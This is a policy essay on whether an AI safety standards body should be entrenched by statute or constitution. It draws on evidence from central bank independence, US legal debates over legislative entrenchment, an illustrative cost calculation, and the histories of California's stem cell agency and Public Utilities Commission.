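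In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, with no sign of slower growth. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand.

The link between central bank independence and low inflation doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, where how often governors were replaced predicted it better. Written protection seems to have helped mainly where governments respected it. Britain offers a cleaner test, because the government surprised investors in May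 1997 by letting the Bank of England set interest rates. Bond prices soon implied that investors expected long-run inflation to be about half a percentage point lower.

AI safety has no equivalent of the inflation rate, which statisticians outside the central bank publish every month, so anyone can see when the bank has missed its target. An AI body has to guard against several dangers, and the worst may never have happened before. It could pass dangerous models for years and still look successful, and if it prevented a disaster, it might be unable to show that it had. The biological test produces a number, but that number is only a proxy for the risk of a real attack, and developers may learn to score well without making their models safer.

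A partial answer may be to divide responsibility as Britain does for monetary policy. The government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and the governor must explain any miss of more than one percentage point in a public letter. A legislature could similarly decide how much biological risk to tolerate and protect only the body that measures it.

Central banks also provide little evidence on whether a standards body should be written into a constitution. The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank all got their independence from ordinary statutes, which later legislatures could have repealed by ordinary votes. The European Central Bank is an exception because its independence rests on treaties that can be changed only if every member state agrees. Most of the evidence from central banks therefore concerns protected terms and clear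 targets.

### The case for keeping the design open

First attempts at designing a standards body usually contain mistakes. California's SB 813 went through several designs for its commission in 2026 before the commission was dropped from the bill. If voters had entrenched any of those designs, correcting it later might have required another ballot.

Ballot measures are also slow for a technology that changes every few months. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* points out that language drafted in 2025 for one AI measure would not have become law until 2027, and that voters would have had to accept or reject the whole text. The legislature could have amended that measure after it passed, though.

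A fixed seat formula also favours whoever had influence when the drafters wrote it. SB 813's June draft reserved one business seat for companies with more than 100 workers and another for smaller ones. If AI takes over much of the work inside AI companies, a developer with 90 employees could build some of the most powerful models in the world and still qualify for the seat intended for small businesses. Those who benefit from the formula would have a strong reason to oppose updating it.

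The democratic objection to entrenchment dates back at least to 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that each generation should govern itself and that laws should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that people would fight bitterly over their property whenever the laws were about to expire.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

American courts hold that one legislature can't bind the next by ordinary statute. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that courts should drop this rule. Suppose Congress bans any model that gives novices an advantage of 10 points, and requires a two-thirds vote of each house to repeal the ban. A later majority might first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. Congress could prevent this by also requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the requirement itself.

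Posner and Vermeule give several reasons why a legislature might want the power to entrench its laws. It could reassure people who have to rely on its promises when they invest, which is Kydland and Prescott's point. It could settle a dispute for a while and turn to other business. It could also choose more stability for some subjects and more flexibility for others, as it already does when it adds a sunset clause.

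Their main reply to the democratic objection is that legislatures already bind their successors by other means. In their example, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It can pass a ban that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal, or it can replace the smooth paths with gravel. Both hinder a later majority that wants to allow bicycles, since it may not have two-thirds of the votes and repaving costs money. They question why the ban should be unconstitutional when nobody thinks the gravel is.

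One difference is that a later majority can repave the park if it is willing to pay for the work, whereas under a two-thirds rule, 51% of legislators can't repeal the law, however much they would pay. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport object on constitutional grounds, in a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013). They argue that a law binding later legislatures works like a constitutional amendment, and that the US Constitution sets out its own, much harder procedure for amendments. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute is weaker than an amendment, since it can't give the government new powers or remove constitutional rights. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) replies in defence of the traditional rule against entrenchment.

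There is also a practical worry that a party expecting to lose the next election could entrench its programme before leaving office. McGinnis and Rappaport suggest letting a law require a supermajority for repeal only if it passed by the same supermajority. Under that rule, it would take a two-thirds vote to create an AI body that only a two-thirds vote could abolish, so one party could rarely design it alone.

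Congress can't formally entrench an AI body without amending the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. But Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, show that politicians can get similar results from ordinary policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. They call this functional entrenchment and ask why the law mostly ignores it while condemning formal entrenchment.

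An AI law could easily have this effect. If every large developer had to hire a licensed auditor, there might be thousands of auditors within a few years, along with university courses to train them and insurers who relied on their reports. All of them would lobby against repeal, so the law would be hard to repeal even without a supermajority clause. But they would defend only the parts of the law that paid them. Auditors would lose their work if the state abolished audits, but would lose little if it raised the threshold from 10 points to 20.

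### A rough calculation

Let V be the value of one year of a good body's work. Suppose the chance that politicians wrongly abolish the body in a given year is 10% without entrenchment and 1% with it, and that each abolition loses four years of work. Entrenchment then saves an average of 0.09 × 4V, or 0.36V, a year.

Suppose also that a serious design fault has a 20% chance of appearing each year, that it reduces the body's value by D for every year it lasts, and that entrenchment delays the repair by four years. The expected loss from the delay is 0.2 × 4D, or 0.8D a year. Entrenchment is then worthwhile only if D is below 0.45V, so it would do more harm than good if such a fault halved the body's usefulness.

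| Change to the assumptions | Yearly saving | Yearly cost | Entrenchment pays if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36V | 0.8D | 0.45V |
| Faults appear with a probability of 5% | 0.36V | 0.2D | 1.8V |
| Entrenchment delays repairs by two years | 0.36V | 0.4D | 0.9V |
| Each abolition costs eight years of work | 0.72V | 0.8D | 0.9V |
| The unentrenched body has only a 4% risk of abolition | 0.12V | 0.8D | 0.15V |
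| Three bodies in ten do harm | 0.144V | 0.8D | 0.18V |

The 4% row may be the most realistic for a body that already has a statute, because statutes are hard to repeal. On these numbers, moving a body from an executive order into an ordinary law could be well worth doing, but moving it from there into a constitution would not.

The last row drops the assumption that every abolition is a mistake. If three bodies in ten do as much harm each year as a good one does good, and politicians abolish both kinds equally often, protecting an average body is worth much less.

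Whether entrenchment is worthwhile also depends on when it happens. If the chance of a fault halves every three years as people gain experience, and a typical fault does 0.7V of harm, entrenchment becomes worthwhile after about two years. But waiting is risky because a new body has few defenders, and it may not help, since AI may create new faults as quickly as the staff fix old ones. All these figures are invented to show that someone who favours entrenchment has to believe that faults will be rare, mild or easy to fix.

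### California's stem cell agency

California has already entrenched a body in a young and fast-moving field. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. In November 2004, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for such research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to distribute the money. CIRM doesn't regulate an industry, but the dispute over its board resembles the one over AI boards.

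The measure protected CIRM through both the state constitution and a statute, according to *Stem Cell Research* (2009), a review by the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body. The constitution established the agency and kept its funding out of the yearly budget process. The formula for its 29 board seats was in the statute, which the legislature could not amend for three years. After that, an amendment had to further the measure's purposes and needed the governor's signature and a 70% vote in each house, so 13 of the 40 senators could block it.

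Eighteen of the 29 members of CIRM's board represented institutions that could receive its grants, and about 80% of the money had gone to institutions with someone on the board. The Little Hoover Commission did not find this surprising, because those institutions included the state's leading research centres. Courts had upheld the arrangement, and members had to sit out votes on their own institutions. But so many did that only seven members decided on one award of $271 million for research buildings.

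Small details also caused trouble. Proposition 71 limited CIRM to 50 employees and 15 outside scientific reviewers. To reduce the reviewers' workload, CIRM had its staff screen applications first, in private. By 2009 the political reason for the design was also weakening, because President Obama had begun to lift Bush's restrictions.

The Commission recommended a board of 15, including four members with no ties to institutions that CIRM funded. CIRM's reply, reproduced in the California Stem Cell Report's *CIRM News Release on Little Hoover Commission Report* (2009), was that the recommendations would slow its progress towards cures. CIRM's lawyers argued that some of the changes needed a new public vote. CIRM also threatened to sue the state, according to *California stem cell agency digs in deeper* by the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of the agency.

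In 2010 the legislature managed to amend the law. It removed the limit on the number of employees and required a performance audit every three years, but did not change the board's seats. The Institute of Medicine's *CIRM's Governance Structure* (2013), part of a review by a national advisory body, then repeated many of the Little Hoover Commission's criticisms. It concluded that the original structure had helped CIRM start quickly and had shielded it from politics, but that a mature agency needed a board with an independent majority and no guaranteed seats for any institution. The reviewers did not look for misconduct by board members and reported none.

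CIRM had not acted on similar advice before, partly because many of the changes would have required another public vote, according to The BMJ (2012). This time the board changed its own rules. Members from institutions eligible for grants could still join discussions in which they had no conflict, but could no longer vote on any application, according to CIRM's *Consideration of final adoption of policy amendments* (2014). Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, called the plan a "very thoughtful and significant response" in CIRM's *Stem Cell Agency's Governing Board Proposes Dramatic Changes*, but also said it fell short of the recommendations, according to California Healthline's *IOM Official Says CIRM's Plan To Reduce Conflicts of Interest Falls Short*.

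Voters revised the original measure 16 years later. CIRM had nearly spent its $3 billion and would have begun closing in the winter of 2020 without new bonds, according to the California Stem Cell Report (2020). Proposition 14 gave it $5.5 billion more. According to Harrison's (2021) slides for CIRM, the new measure let the officials who appoint board members remove them if 60% of the board recommends it, and required the board to review its conflict-of-interest rules every four years. But it also enlarged the board to 35, although the Little Hoover Commission had wanted 15, and added two seats for University of California campuses. It also brought back a limit on staff, this time of 70, with up to 15 more for work on patients' access to treatment.

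### What entrenchment hindered and protected

CIRM's critics can fairly blame entrenchment for the long survival of the seat formula, but the 70% rule is harder to blame for the failure of particular bills. The Little Hoover Commission counted at least six unsuccessful attempts to amend the law. Those whose outcomes it described died in committee, had the relevant provisions removed or were vetoed by a governor, all of which can happen to any bill. The rule may still have discouraged legislators from proposing bolder changes.

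Entrenchment's benefits are also uncertain. The main political threat to stem cell research came from the federal government, which California's 70% rule could not stop. Several legislators who wanted to amend the law had been early supporters of the research, and the drafters turned some of these allies into critics by shutting them out. Constitutional status also did not prevent a lawsuit from delaying the bonds for two years. CIRM probably benefited more from its guaranteed funding than from its protected board seats.

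CIRM's record also weakens the claim that a secure body keeps its staff. The Institute of Medicine counted five permanent or temporary presidents and four chief scientific officers since 2006. It suspected that this turnover resulted from the unclear division of work between the president and the board's chair that Proposition 71 had written into law.

### The Public Utilities Commission

California's Public Utilities Commission has constitutional protection too, but has been easier to adapt. It began as an elected railroad commission under the constitution of 1879, and historians generally describe the Southern Pacific Railroad as having dominated it for about 30 years. Constitutional status protected the commission even though it was weak. In 1911 reformers persuaded voters to amend the constitution, and the governor has since appointed the commissioners.

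| Feature | Stem cell agency, as created in 2004 | Public Utilities Commission today |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Constitution | Constitution |
| Seats | 29, many for particular kinds of institution | Five, none for an interest group |
| Members' interests | Members may come from institutions seeking grants | The constitution forbids a financial interest in a regulated company |
| Changing the body's duties | 70% of each house, and only to further the measure's purposes | Ordinary statute, within limits |
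| Money | Bonds that would run out | Mostly fees from utilities |

For example, the legislature created a wildfire safety division inside the commission in 2019 and transferred its work to another agency in 2021, without asking voters either time.

Flexibility hasn't stopped the commission from getting too close to the companies it regulates. In 2014, emails showed that executives of the utility PG&E had privately discussed with commission officials which judge should hear one of the company's cases. Two years later, a legislator proposed asking voters to take the commission out of the constitution, but the measure never reached the ballot. The legislature did tighten the rules on private contact, which needed only an ordinary statute. That was a better result than CIRM's critics got in 2010, though the new rules didn't threaten any commissioner's seat.

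### Protecting some parts and leaving others open

The commission's design suggests protecting a body's existence but not its seats. In the earlier calculation, suppose the protected part is so simple that the chance of a fault appearing in it is only 2% a year. Suppose also that protection cuts the risk of abolition only to 5%, because a hostile government can still cut the body's funding. Protection then saves 0.2V a year and adds 0.08D in expected harm, so it is worthwhile unless the harm from a fault exceeds 2.5 times the value of the body's work.

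Similarly, the Texas constitution provides for a state cancer research institute, while ordinary law sets the rules for its board. None of the board's 11 members came from institutions receiving grants, according to the Institute of Medicine, but in 2012 it emerged that the institute had approved an $11 million grant without scientific review. The legislature rewrote the institute's rules the next year. However, this design also lets a legislature pack the board of a body it can't abolish. Applying new seat formulas only as members' terms end would slow this down.

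A second option is to let the legislature strengthen the body but not weaken it, as one of the AI measures proposed for California's 2026 ballot would have done. This makes sense if leniency is much more dangerous than strictness. But people may disagree about which changes strengthen a body. The Little Hoover Commission thought a smaller board would serve Proposition 71's purposes, CIRM's lawyers disagreed, and the state's lawyers said the courts had given no clear guidance. An AI body would face similar disputes. If biologists developed a more realistic laboratory trial and set its limit at 12 points, a developer's rival could sue, arguing that this weakened the standard because the old limit was 10.

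Scheduled reviews can find faults, but they don't fix them. CIRM's board kept the same seats through several reviews between 2009 and 2012. The California State Controller's Office's *Comparison Chart* sets out the reviews' overlapping advice side by side. Congress used a stronger method to close military bases, which members supported in principle but opposed in the areas they represented. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president had approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. A review panel for an AI standards body could have the same power over the body's seats and procedures. The panel's changes would then take effect by default, though whoever appointed the panel would gain considerable influence.

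A sunset clause goes furthest, because the body ends if legislators do nothing. This can work as a trial period. Congress gave the Federal Reserve a 20-year charter in 1913 and made it permanent in 1927. But the First Bank of the United States, an early central bank, closed in 1811 after its renewal failed by a single vote in each chamber. A deadline also gives leverage to people with unrelated demands. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board and four other licensing boards faced closure because the lieutenant governor held up their renewal to force a special session on other bills, including one on access to public toilets.

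Suppose a good AI body would fail to win renewal one time in four. A five-year sunset clause would then add about 5 percentage points to its yearly risk of abolition, a loss of 0.2V, where V is the body's value. If the deadline also brought each repair forward by a year, it would prevent 0.2D of harm, where D is the harm from a typical fault. The clause would be worthwhile only if D were greater than V.

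Putting the expiry date on the seat formula would be safer. The formula could lapse after six years and, unless the legislature passed a new formula, be replaced by a default set in the law, such as a board with no company votes. Companies that wanted to keep their seats would then have to persuade the legislature to renew them.
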